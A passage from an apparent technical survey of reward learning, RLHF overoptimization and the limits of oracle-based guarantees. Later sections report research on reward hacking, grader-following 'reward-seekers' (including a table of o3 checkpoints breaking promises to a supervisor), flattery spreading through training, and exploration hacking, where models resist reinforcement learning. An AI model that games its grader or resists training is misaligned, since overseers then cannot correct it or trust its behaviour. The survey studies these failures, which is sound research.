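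If the data give every action in every state a positive probability, the distribution is safe for a small enough ε. As the error shrinks to zero, the learned reward must approach the true reward everywhere, until a policy optimal for one is also optimal for the other. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for regularized training. However, the required ε depends on the smallest probability in the data. With 10^470 possible responses, at least one has a probability of 10^(−470) or less. A mistake of size 1 on that response adds no more than 10^(−470) to the expected error, so ε would have to be smaller than that to exclude it.

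In practice, developers stop at some achievable error, so the more relevant theorem fixes ε first. It shows that a data distribution is unsafe whenever some policy has regret of at least L and the data rarely include what that policy does. Fluri's example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can come in many styles, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of these styles will be rare in the training data. A reward model can rate a rare style highly with almost no increase in test error. If there are 1,000 such styles, at least one makes up no more than 0.1% of any dataset. With enough styles for a given ε, every data distribution is unsafe.

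Fluri and colleagues prove that RLHF with a KL penalty has the same problem if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives some bad response a positive but sufficiently low probability. The KL penalty for always giving a response with reference probability p is β ln(1/p), so a mistake in the learned reward only slightly larger than this can outweigh it. If p falls from 10^(−4) to 10^(−8), the mistake needed to outweigh the penalty doubles, but its weight in the test error falls by a factor of 10,000.

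These are worst-case results, in which a single bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it. A network that has learned to penalize bomb instructions in plain English may well penalize the emoji version too. Fluri treats the results as weak evidence that current techniques are not ready for high-stakes uses, and leaves open how far the results explain real failures such as jailbreaks.

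Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put a number on the worst case. They measure the reward model's squared error ε² on responses from π_ref, and define C as the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the comparison policy's own responses, instead of its maximum. For any algorithm, there are cases where the regret on the true reward is at least

¼ · √(C · ε²).

With a typical error of 0.01 and C = 10,000, this is 0.25, a quarter of the range if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Extra computation can't reduce it, because the reward model doesn't contain the missing information.

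The distribution of the errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can work well if large errors are extremely rare (light-tailed), but can fail if they are merely uncommon (heavy-tailed). Suppose an error of at least s occurs with probability 1/s², so that an error of at least a million has probability 10^(−12). A policy that produces such responses 0.1% of the time has an average learned reward of at least about 1,000, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.02. The other 99.9% of its responses are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured were consistent with light-tailed error, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

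### Measurements of overoptimization

According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In alignment training, the corresponding failure is *overoptimization*, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. In the standard experiment, from 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and trained smaller reward models on its judgments. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, the gold reward rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined.

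Their curves did not yield a clean rule for how much preference data a given amount of optimization requires, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They model the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution and prove that, with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √(min{log M, K}). The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by just 41%.

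Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80%. They used best-of-N and reweighted samples instead of training a policy. They also used the gold reward to find each peak, which a developer can't do without access to the true reward.

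Experiments that train policies show that a judge's test accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of the resulting policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges and a fixed 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. Judges that reasoned before their verdict agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed test set than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with the reasoning judges reached a lower peak gold rating. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. In a separate test, a judge saved partway through its own training, at 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than a later version at 82.3%.

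In the same study, a stronger KL penalty was not always better. When its weight β fell from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 on an Elo scale, which rates policies by their wins in pairwise comparisons. But the gold judge is also a learned model and may have flaws. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy had the same opening line. When a different large model compared the best stories from the two kinds of training, it chose those from training with immediate-answer judges in only 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

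In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate mistakes in applying a standard from gaps in the standard itself. They trained models on medical and science questions using rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a verifier model checks one by one. Three stronger models that played no part in training checked the same criteria. With a weak verifier, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with a strong verifier it stayed between 15% and 21%.

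Even with the strong verifier, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A more accurate verifier can't fix this, because the rubric doesn't give enough weight to the qualities that got worse.

### Better coverage and pessimism

The most direct remedy is to collect data on everything the trained policy might do. The standard guarantees for plain reward maximization and DPO assume such data, since they depend on how well the data covers the worst-covered policy in the class. No dataset can cover every possible long text response. Developers can instead keep collecting comparisons from the current policy as it changes, so that the labels cover the responses it now produces, but this is expensive.

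*Pessimism* requires less of the data. The learner assumes that a response's true reward may be lower than its estimate when the data contain little information about that response. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a KL penalty is too weak for this purpose. They add a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which averages the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) rather than its logarithm. Their method, χPO, is a small change to DPO. It replaces log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio, and limits how far apart the implied rewards can be.

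With rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy under this combined penalty raises a response's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β. Under the KL penalty alone, the factor can reach about e^(R/β). In the example with the harmful response, the optimal policy under the combined penalty produces that response 0.09% of the time at β = 0.1 and 0.5% at β = 0.02, compared with 69% and nearly 100% under KL alone.

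Unlike a guarantee about the learned reward, the theorem for χPO bounds regret on the *true* reward. With n comparisons and a well-chosen β, the regret against any comparison policy is at most of order

V · e^(2R) · √(C · log(|Π|/δ)/n),

where C is the average coverage ratio for that one comparison policy and V limits the range of the rewards implied by policies in Π. The learner can therefore compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover other policies badly. The theorem has several conditions:

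- The compared responses come from π_ref, and people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model for the true reward.
- Π contains the exact optimum of the new objective, and the optimizer finds the best fit to the data.
- The developer sets β using C, which depends on the unknown best policy. A choice that ignores C gives a weaker bound.

Pessimism doesn't correct the labelers' mistakes. Like the imitation bound, this bound is vacuous for large networks at realistic amounts of data. With a billion 16-bit parameters, R = 1, V = 2 and C = 1, it stays above 1 until there are about 2.4 trillion comparisons, ignoring constants. The theorem is more useful for choosing between penalties than for certifying a particular model.

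Pessimism also suppresses good responses that are rare. If the reference policy writes a correct proof once in a million attempts, the χPO optimum at β = 0.02 writes one about 47 times in a million, even if the reward model rates proofs perfectly. The penalty depends only on the two policies' probabilities, so it applies equally to rare successes and rare mistakes.

Huang, Block and colleagues apply the same kind of penalty when the model answers a prompt, without further training. They prove that ordinary best-of-N gets worse once N passes a threshold, while their method, InferenceTimePessimism, doesn't degrade however large N becomes. On a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while InferenceTimePessimism avoided the fall.

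### Stopping before the true reward falls

Another option is to keep the flawed reward but optimize it less. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses geometry to derive a rule for when to stop optimizing. The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in which average reward increases.

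Training starts inside the solid and moves in the direction of the learned reward. If the angle θ between the learned and true directions is below 90°, the true reward rises too. When training reaches a face, it can't go further in that direction, so it moves along the face. The learned reward still rises, but the true reward may now fall. In experiments on small simulated environments, Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases.

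Their rule is to stop when the learned reward gained per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the learned reward's direction vector. If θ is a correct upper limit on the angle, this provably prevents the fall. For reward vectors of length 1 and training that follows the steepest path, the regret on the true reward is at most

D − d · cos θ,

where D is the greatest distance between any two policies and d is the distance between the starting policy and the final one. While training moves straight through the interior, each unit of distance adds cos θ to the true reward, which is where the second term comes from. At θ = 60°, the bound is still half of D even if training crosses the entire solid, so it may say little about how good the final policy is. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the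 environment.

The rule requires knowing θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the learning method and the amount of data, or from expensive expert judgments of the true reward. If the estimate is too low, the rule may stop training too late and provide no protection. In the example with the harmful response, the learned and true rewards point in opposite directions, so any training makes the policy worse and the only safe choice is not to train at all.

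For language models, Mahmoud and colleagues found a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They generate answers with the rubric in the prompt, then measure how much less probability the model gives those answers when the rubric is removed. In all four main training runs, this gap closely tracked the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training reward didn't show when to stop, because it kept rising until the end of the run or close to it. No theorem guarantees that the signal will work for other models or tasks.

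### Treating alignment as generalization

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes replacing the single reward with a large population of requirements, called proxies. Each has a loss function, a distribution of cases and a maximum acceptable average loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to drive roughly as people do on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in a set of rare hazards. Driving even more like a person on ordinary roads can't make up for failing on the hazards. The alignment question is then whether a model that meets the requirements used in training also meets others from the same population.

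Their results on testing apply to any finished model, so they don't require an oracle. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and a developer draws 600 requirements at random and tests the model on 35 new cases for each. If the model violates more than 1% of all requirements by more than 0.1, it has at most a 5% chance of passing all 600 tests. Testing the trained model can reveal mistakes that a test of the reward model misses. The harmful response in the example is rare in the reference policy's output, but at β = 0.1 five samples from the trained policy would almost certainly include it. Someone still needs a reliable way to recognize it as harmful. Developers who change the model in response to the results also need new requirements for the next test.

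The training result does assume an oracle. In each round of *proxy-boosting*, the developer assigns weights to the requirements, trains a model on the weighted mixture, tests it on new cases and raises the weights of the requirements it does worst on. The final system picks one of these models at random each time it runs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that, with high probability, this system meets every training requirement on average, under two assumptions:

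- Some single model in the class meets essentially every requirement with a margin γ to spare.
- For any weights, the oracle returns a model whose weighted average loss is within ξ of the best possible, where ξ is smaller than γ.

With 100 requirements, γ − ξ = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 24,000 rounds, each with an oracle call. If every call means training a large model, that many calls would far exceed any realistic budget. The guarantee also covers only the average over the models, so some models may violate requirements that the system as a whole meets.

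Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not settle when a model that meets the training requirements will also meet unseen ones. Choosing the population is also difficult, because neither the test nor the training guarantee covers a kind of harm that the population leaves out. They suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements, but warn that the agent might have the same blind spots as the model being trained.

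## Testing whether real training behaves like the oracle

Even with a sound reward, an oracle-relative guarantee applies to a trained model only if training gets close to what the oracle would return. Developers can rarely check this directly because they don't know the best policy. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) avoided this problem in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* by choosing environments that a computer can solve exactly.

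### Environments with a known best policy

Their collection, BRIDGE, contains 67 Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a suite of simple video games) and 33 grid worlds. All 155 environments are deterministic, so the same actions always have the same result. Laidlaw and colleagues wrote a program to list every state of each environment, shortening some games to keep the lists manageable. From these lists they computed the best policy and the number of steps that several theorems give for finding it. They then ran PPO and DQN, which learns to predict the value of each action, for five million steps on each environment.

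PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117. At this budget, a theorem that assumes PPO is an exact policy optimizer would not apply to the 60 environments where PPO didn't find one. Whether a theorem that tolerates an error of ε would apply there depends on how far PPO fell short, which the count doesn't measure.

The existing bounds were mostly poor guides to which environments PPO would find hard.

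| Bound | What it depends on | Rank correlation with PPO's actual steps | Typical factor between bound and reality | Accuracy in predicting whether PPO succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Number of actions, episode length | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Covering length | Time for random play to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Planning window | How far ahead a learner must consider rewards | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
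| Planned exploration | Number of states | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | Lookahead needed when random play fills in the rest | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

Always predicting success would be right 61% of the time, so the worst-case bound is nearly useless here. The bound for planned exploration is closest in size but hardly tracks difficulty. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to the theorem being about algorithms that seek out unfamiliar states, whereas PPO and DQN explore at random.

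The effective horizon is their own measure, and it came from a surprising observation. In 104 of the environments, a player could act optimally by asking, in each state, which action would lead to the most reward if all later actions were *random*. PPO solved 77% of these environments and 29% of the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues turned the observation into a simple algorithm:

1. From the current state, try every sequence of k actions.
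2. After each sequence, play randomly to the end of the episode, repeat this m times, and average the total reward.
3. Fix the first action of the best sequence, and continue from the next state.

With A actions and T steps per episode, this takes T²·A^k·m steps, which equals T²·A^H if H = k + log_A(m). The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, the effective horizon is at most 10.2, so the bound is about 180 million steps, compared with about 10^25 in the worst case. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

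H depends heavily on the reward. If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, H is about as long as the episode. If every correct action earns a reward, H is small, even when the rewards arrive only at the end. PPO can therefore optimize one reward well and fail on another in the same environment. RPO's theorem assumes an optimizer that works for every reward, and good results on the task's own reward don't establish that.

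The measure has limits even on BRIDGE. Laidlaw and colleagues changed the rewards in the grid worlds to give more frequent feedback without changing the best policy. The predicted effect on training time correlated with the actual effect at only 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The planning-window bound did better for DQN, at 0.70. The theory also leaves out generalization, the ability to reuse in one state what worked in a similar one. A developer can't calculate H for a language model, because nobody can list the states of its environment. A later paper by Laidlaw, Zhu, Russell and Dragan extended the analysis to environments with random transitions.

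An algorithm can also succeed for reasons other than those in its derivation. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom et al., 2020) compared the inner workings of PPO and a related algorithm with the theory that motivated them. The estimated gradients correlated poorly with the true gradient, the value networks didn't fit the true values, and the objective that the algorithms optimized at each step often didn't match the true reward. The agents still learned, so their good scores were evidence that the algorithms worked on those tasks, but only weak evidence for any theorem that assumed accurate gradients.

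### How DPO departs from its derivation

DPO, which trains a language model directly on comparisons, often lowers the probability of preferred responses in practice, even though it should raise it. The loss allows this because it depends only on how the preferred response's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. For example, if a dataset compares two ways of refusing a dangerous request and no comparison includes the harmful answer, the loss could fall even while probability shifts from both refusals to the harmful answer.

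| Response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred refusal | 40% | 20% |
| Rejected refusal | 40% | 1% |
| Harmful answer | 20% | 79% |

With β = 1, the loss on this pair drops from 0.69 to 0.05, which looks like excellent progress.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced a real case of this in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They trace the effect to pairs of responses that the model represents similarly, such as two refusals. Lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowers the probability of the preferred one, so probability shifts to other responses.

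The exact KL-regularized optimum could not behave like this if the harmful answer had the lowest true reward, because the formula for π_opt never raises the probability of the lowest-reward response. But a fall in the probability of preferred responses doesn't prove that training departed from the theory. If the responses in the dataset came from π_ref, their average log-probability is expected to fall under any policy other than π_ref, including π_opt. A preferred response can also lose probability to an even better third response. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to sample from the trained model and see which responses have gained probability.

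### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the reference policy

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the formula for π_opt multiplies the probability of every correct response to a prompt by the same factor, which is at least 1. So no problem should become harder for the model, and the ratio between the probabilities of two correct solutions to a problem should stay the same.

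Researchers can use *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, to check whether training makes problems harder to solve. The exact optimum would do at least as well as the reference policy for every k. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found that trained models did better with one sample but that the base models overtook them when k was large. As a hypothetical example, a base model with a 5% chance of solving each problem on each attempt will almost certainly solve each one at least once in 256 attempts. If training produces a model that always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest, pass@1 rises from 5% to 70%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 70%.

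So those training runs did not behave like the oracle, although some of the gap may be a failure to generalize, because the test problems were different from the training problems. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer, with a KL penalty and occasional resets of the reference policy, and it solved some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt. The earlier result therefore does not establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

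Training can change the ratio between the probabilities of correct solutions even when the gradient is exact. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, or logit, for each of three responses to a prompt. Training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in tiny steps, with no KL penalty. The table compares the trained policy with the KL-regularized optimum when each is right 99% of the time.

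| Response | Start | KL-regularized optimum | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct solution | 9% | 89.1% | 98.6% |
| Rare correct solution | 1% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong answer | 90% | 1% | 1% |

The rare solution is just as correct as the common one, yet it ends up less likely than it was at the start. The gradient raises each correct response's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the common solution's logit rises faster. Adding a KL penalty would restore the original ratio of their probabilities, but only if training ran long enough.

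The blog post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer dynamics". *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a related effect for groups of similar solutions. A correct solution that does worse than its group's average can receive a negative incentive, and the derivation implies that training may discard correct strategies because they are less general. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) cites the study by Yue and colleagues and another from 2025 for the finding that reinforcement learning narrows the range of outputs in real models.

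A narrow policy may be fine for a user who wants one correct answer, but narrowness matters more when a theorem relies on coverage, because the model trained in one round may serve as the reference policy for the next. If the first round made a rare response rarer, finding it in the next round will take more samples.

### Predictable training

If training followed a simple law, a developer might not need an oracle to forecast the result. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found such regularities in 13 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained with 10 algorithms. They calculated how much training changed each weight matrix and split the change into *rank-1* pieces, each the product of a column of numbers and a row of numbers. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a single piece needs about 8,000 numbers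 instead of 17 million. Adding only the largest piece of each change to the base model, scaled up to the size of the full change, recovered 99.17% of the trained model's reasoning performance on average.

This piece also changed in a nearly straight line during training. Cai and colleagues could therefore extrapolate its later state from early checkpoints, with an average error below 5%, and skip much of the run. They report speed-ups of up to 2.5 times while keeping more than 96% of the performance. Neither regularity appeared when they trained the same models by imitation.

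However, the forecast is only about where this training run will end up. The calculation doesn't use the optimal policy, so even a perfectly straight path could stop well short of that policy. Cai and colleagues also measured only reasoning benchmarks, and the part of the update they discarded may affect other behavior.

### What a high reward leaves open

Even if a developer has checked that a trained policy scores as well as the oracle's on the training objective, the two policies may behave differently. The KL-regularized objective has only one optimal policy on prompts that come up in training, but it doesn't constrain the model on any other prompt. If the policy is only close to optimal, or the objective has no KL penalty, many different policies can earn the same score even on the training prompts.

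Such differences appear in ordinary training runs. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compares eight-billion-parameter agents that were prepared differently before reinforcement learning. Their rewards overlapped during training and ended at the same level, but the entropy of their choices, a measure of randomness, began to diverge near step 20 and stayed apart. Whether this difference matters depends on how the agents behave.

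Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, offer a way to keep track of behavior that the reward doesn't mention. They give every response a score s for some trait, such as flattery, and define ω as the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait then changes by

Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs],

where the average runs over responses from the old policy and Δs is the change in a response's own score. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. A flattering response is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it, so for traits of the text itself the second term is zero.

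Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and it flatters the user in 60% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. If training makes every answer correct and changes nothing else, it multiplies the probability of each correct answer by ω = 2 and of each wrong answer by ω = 0. The covariance between ω and flattery is 0.2, so flattery rises from 40% to 60% of answers. An exact oracle would produce the same kind of side effect, because replacing π_ref with π_opt also multiplies each answer's probability by a factor, ω = exp(r/β)/Z. Any trait that correlates with this factor will become more or less common.

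Soubki and colleagues first simulated a policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on each action's hidden quality. They made a trait that had no effect on reward either more or less common among high-quality actions. The policy came to show the trait more often in the first case and less often in the second.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from a supposed user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right and ran each condition three times, for 100 updates. When the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect on the final model. When the hints were right 75% or 90% of the time, two out of three runs produced a model that followed nearly every wrong hint. At 50%, one out of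 three runs did. The Price equation accounted for the average change in each condition to within 0.016.

These results also show training falling short of the oracle. When 75% of the hints are right, a model that follows every hint is right about 75% of the time, whereas the model trained without hints answered 99% of the test questions correctly. An exact optimizer would therefore have done the arithmetic instead of following the hints. Following hints did raise the reward in this experiment, so it was more of a shortcut, and the simulation is a clearer example of hitchhiking.

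In a third test, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a two-billion-parameter model while it learned to solve word problems. The predicted changes between checkpoints correlated with the measured ones at 0.98. However, the Price equation is true by definition, so this agreement mainly shows that their sampling was accurate. Calculating ω requires the updated model, and Soubki and colleagues say that their method accounts for changes but doesn't forecast them.

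### Models that follow the grader

The most worrying difference between policies with equal reward is what drives their behavior. One model may write honest reports because its developers want honesty, and another because it expects the grader, the process that scores its outputs, to reward them. The two models act alike as long as the grader rewards honest reports. Researchers call the second kind of model a *reward-seeker*.

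Reward-seeking is different from *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a reward-seeking model that could cheat on a programming task but solves it properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the cheating.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two kinds of model by changing what they believe about the grader:

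1. Generate thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, according to which the grader rewards one thing and the company's leadership wants the opposite.
2. Train a copy of the model on these documents.
3. Train another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same task, and measure how far their behavior differs in the grader's favor.

The contrast is necessary because a model that is simply helpful might treat the grader's preference as evidence of what people want. Højmark and colleagues train the beliefs into the model because stating them in a prompt may let it detect that it is being tested.

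They applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint on documents about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and tested the copies on 14 sets of tasks. On average, the tendency to side with the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints. The change was much smaller for conflicts between other authorities, such as users and EU law, which counts against the explanation that later checkpoints simply absorb documents better.

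Another experiment was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards task completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An evaluation under those conditions would have favored the late checkpoint, even though its honesty depended more on the grader.

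Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models, trained to please graders, users and leadership respectively, and it usually identified the right target. But on three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users seemed to favor the grader slightly. They attribute this to weak training of that model, which had started out favoring the grader. The increase across o3's checkpoints was uneven, with mixed evidence on two of the four main sets of tasks.

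It may not extend to other models either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the method to Olmo 3 and did not reproduce the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The two models differ in the amount and kind of training, so both results can be right.

### Why training might favor one policy over another

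A theory of how training selects policies would help predict which policy emerges when the reward alone doesn't determine it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes that a pattern of thinking spreads to the extent that it causes behavior that gets it selected, and that the starting model's tendencies also matter. On this view, reward-seeking has an advantage because it can work in almost any training environment. But Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motivations that do equally well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

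*Physics of RL* puts the idea into a toy model where each attempt at a task uses either reasoning about reward or skills specific to that task. Both approaches improve with practice, and practice in one environment carries over to others. Under these assumptions, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, even if it is very rare at the start. If the same holds for real models, training on more kinds of tasks, a common remedy for overfitting to a flawed reward, could make reward-seeking more common. The prediction depends on reward-seeking giving an average advantage in skill and transferring between environments at least as well as the specific skills do. It also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a reward-seeker do it. A commenter on the post objected that the toy model doesn't account for the effort of learning a skill. If reasoning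 about reward only helps a model that has already learned the task, training might just as well develop the specific skill further.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers can use it to test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. The team checked the framework on several training pipelines.

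### A trainer with a stake in the result

The oracles in these theorems have no preferences about the outcome. A planner returns the best policy for whatever reward it is given. But a language model in training generates the responses it learns from, so it could influence how training changes it. Researchers call this *exploration hacking*, and experiments have shown that models can be made to resist reinforcement learning.

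A theorem that allows an error of ε doesn't depend on the cause of the error, so the bound would still hold if resistance caused an error of less than ε. But ε is hard to estimate. A developer normally tests an optimizer on some tasks and assumes that it will do about as well on similar ones. If the model's own aims affect the result, accurate optimization on tasks that don't affect those aims is poor evidence about a task that does.

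### What a developer can measure

On the KL-regularized objective, a developer can sometimes measure the distance to the oracle directly. The optimal policy's value on a prompt is β log Z(x), so the regret on that prompt is

β log Z(x) − (average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)).

If rewards are 0 or 1 and the reference policy succeeds with probability p, then Z(x) = 1 − p + p · e^(1/β). Suppose p is 20%, β is 0.1, and the trained model succeeds 75% of the time with a KL divergence of 1. The objective is 0.84 at the optimum and 0.65 for the trained policy, so the regret is 0.19, and a theorem that assumes ε = 0.01 doesn't apply to this prompt.

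The estimate fails when good responses are very rare, such as a correct proof that the reference policy writes once in a million attempts. A developer who draws 10,000 samples will probably see no correct proof, so a policy that never writes a correct one appears to have no regret. The estimate also uses the developer's own reward, including its mistakes.

Pass@k on held-out problems can reveal a loss of ability, but it can stay high while the model loses all but one way of solving each problem. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* suggests counting the distinct solution routes among k samples before and after training, which would detect that loss on the problems tested.

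Tracking traits across checkpoints works only for traits that someone has thought to score. Simple counts can show whether a trait is spreading. The Price equation can help attribute the change, but it needs closely spaced checkpoints. If an update makes each token of a 1,000-token response 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 21,000 times more likely, and a few such responses can dominate the estimate.

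Reading a model's written reasoning can expose reward-seeking but can't rule it out. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of internal activations that found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. These included episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Their own method doesn't rely on written reasoning, but a result of zero could mean that the model isn't a reward-seeker on those tasks, or that it failed to recall the documents while doing them.

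## Deciding what an idealized model supports

If a trained policy is far from what the oracle would return, the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it, but the theorem may still be informative. Physicists calculate with frictionless planes and perfect vacuums, although neither exists. Philosophers of science have studied when such calculations are evidence about real systems, and much of their work applies to oracles.

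### Approximations and fictitious systems

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes approximations from idealizations, which scientists often conflate. An approximation is an inexact description of the real system. An idealization, in his narrow sense, is a different system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the real one. For example, when a body falls through thin air, its speed after t seconds is at first close to gt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Describing its speed as gt is an approximation. A second body that falls through a perfect vacuum at a speed of exactly gt is an idealization.

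The vacuum model is accurate for only some questions about a falling body. In Norton's example, the body's speed in air is (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)), where k is the strength of the air resistance. With g = 10 and k = 0.01, the speed after one second is 9.95, compared with 10 in a vacuum. After 1,000 seconds it is about 1,000 instead of 10,000. At any fixed time, the difference approaches zero as k does. But for any fixed k above zero, the speed in air eventually levels off, while the speed in a vacuum keeps increasing.

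Norton uses geometry to show how a limit can mislead. If you stretch a sphere of radius 1 in one direction into a longer and longer ellipsoid, its shape approaches an infinite cylinder, and its ratio of surface area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. But the infinite cylinder's ratio is 2, so the cylinder is a poor idealization of long ellipsoids, even though 2.36 closely approximates their ratio. If you instead cut the sphere in half and insert a longer and longer tube between the halves, the capsule's ratio approaches 2, and the same cylinder is a good idealization.

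An exact oracle is a fictitious system in this sense. Treating a theorem about it as evidence about a very good optimizer assumes that the guaranteed property behaves like the capsule's ratio. A theorem that allows an error of ε doesn't require this assumption, because it applies directly to inexact oracles.

### The order of the limits in Thompson sampling

In Thompson sampling, one property behaves like the capsule and another like the ellipsoid. Suppose there are two actions whose average rewards differ by Δ, and the approximate sampler stays within a KL divergence of ε from the exact posterior in every round. Over T rounds, the divergence between the histories of the exact and approximate learners is then at most Tε. A standard inequality turns this into a limit on how much the expected regret can change:

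Δ · T · √(Tε/2).

With Δ = 0.1 and 100 rounds, an ε of 0.0001 changes the regret by at most 0.71, and an ε of 0.000001 changes it by at most 0.07. So for a fixed number of rounds, regret approaches its exact value smoothly as the error shrinks.

If ε stays fixed while T grows, the formula soon becomes useless. At a million rounds and ε = 0.000001, it allows regret to change by about 71,000, when the largest possible regret is 100,000. Phan and colleagues proved that regret can indeed grow in proportion to T at any constant ε. A sampler that explores too much causes this even if it is used in only a tenth of the rounds, however good the learner is in the rest.

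The contrast is visible in the earlier example, where an exact learner has a regret of √T and, in each round, the oracle's errors add a chance p of taking an action that is worse by 0.2.

| Chance of an error per round | Growth of total regret | Long-run average regret | Rounds until errors double the regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Proportional to T | 0.002 | 250,000 |
| 0.1% | Proportional to T | 0.0002 | 25 million |
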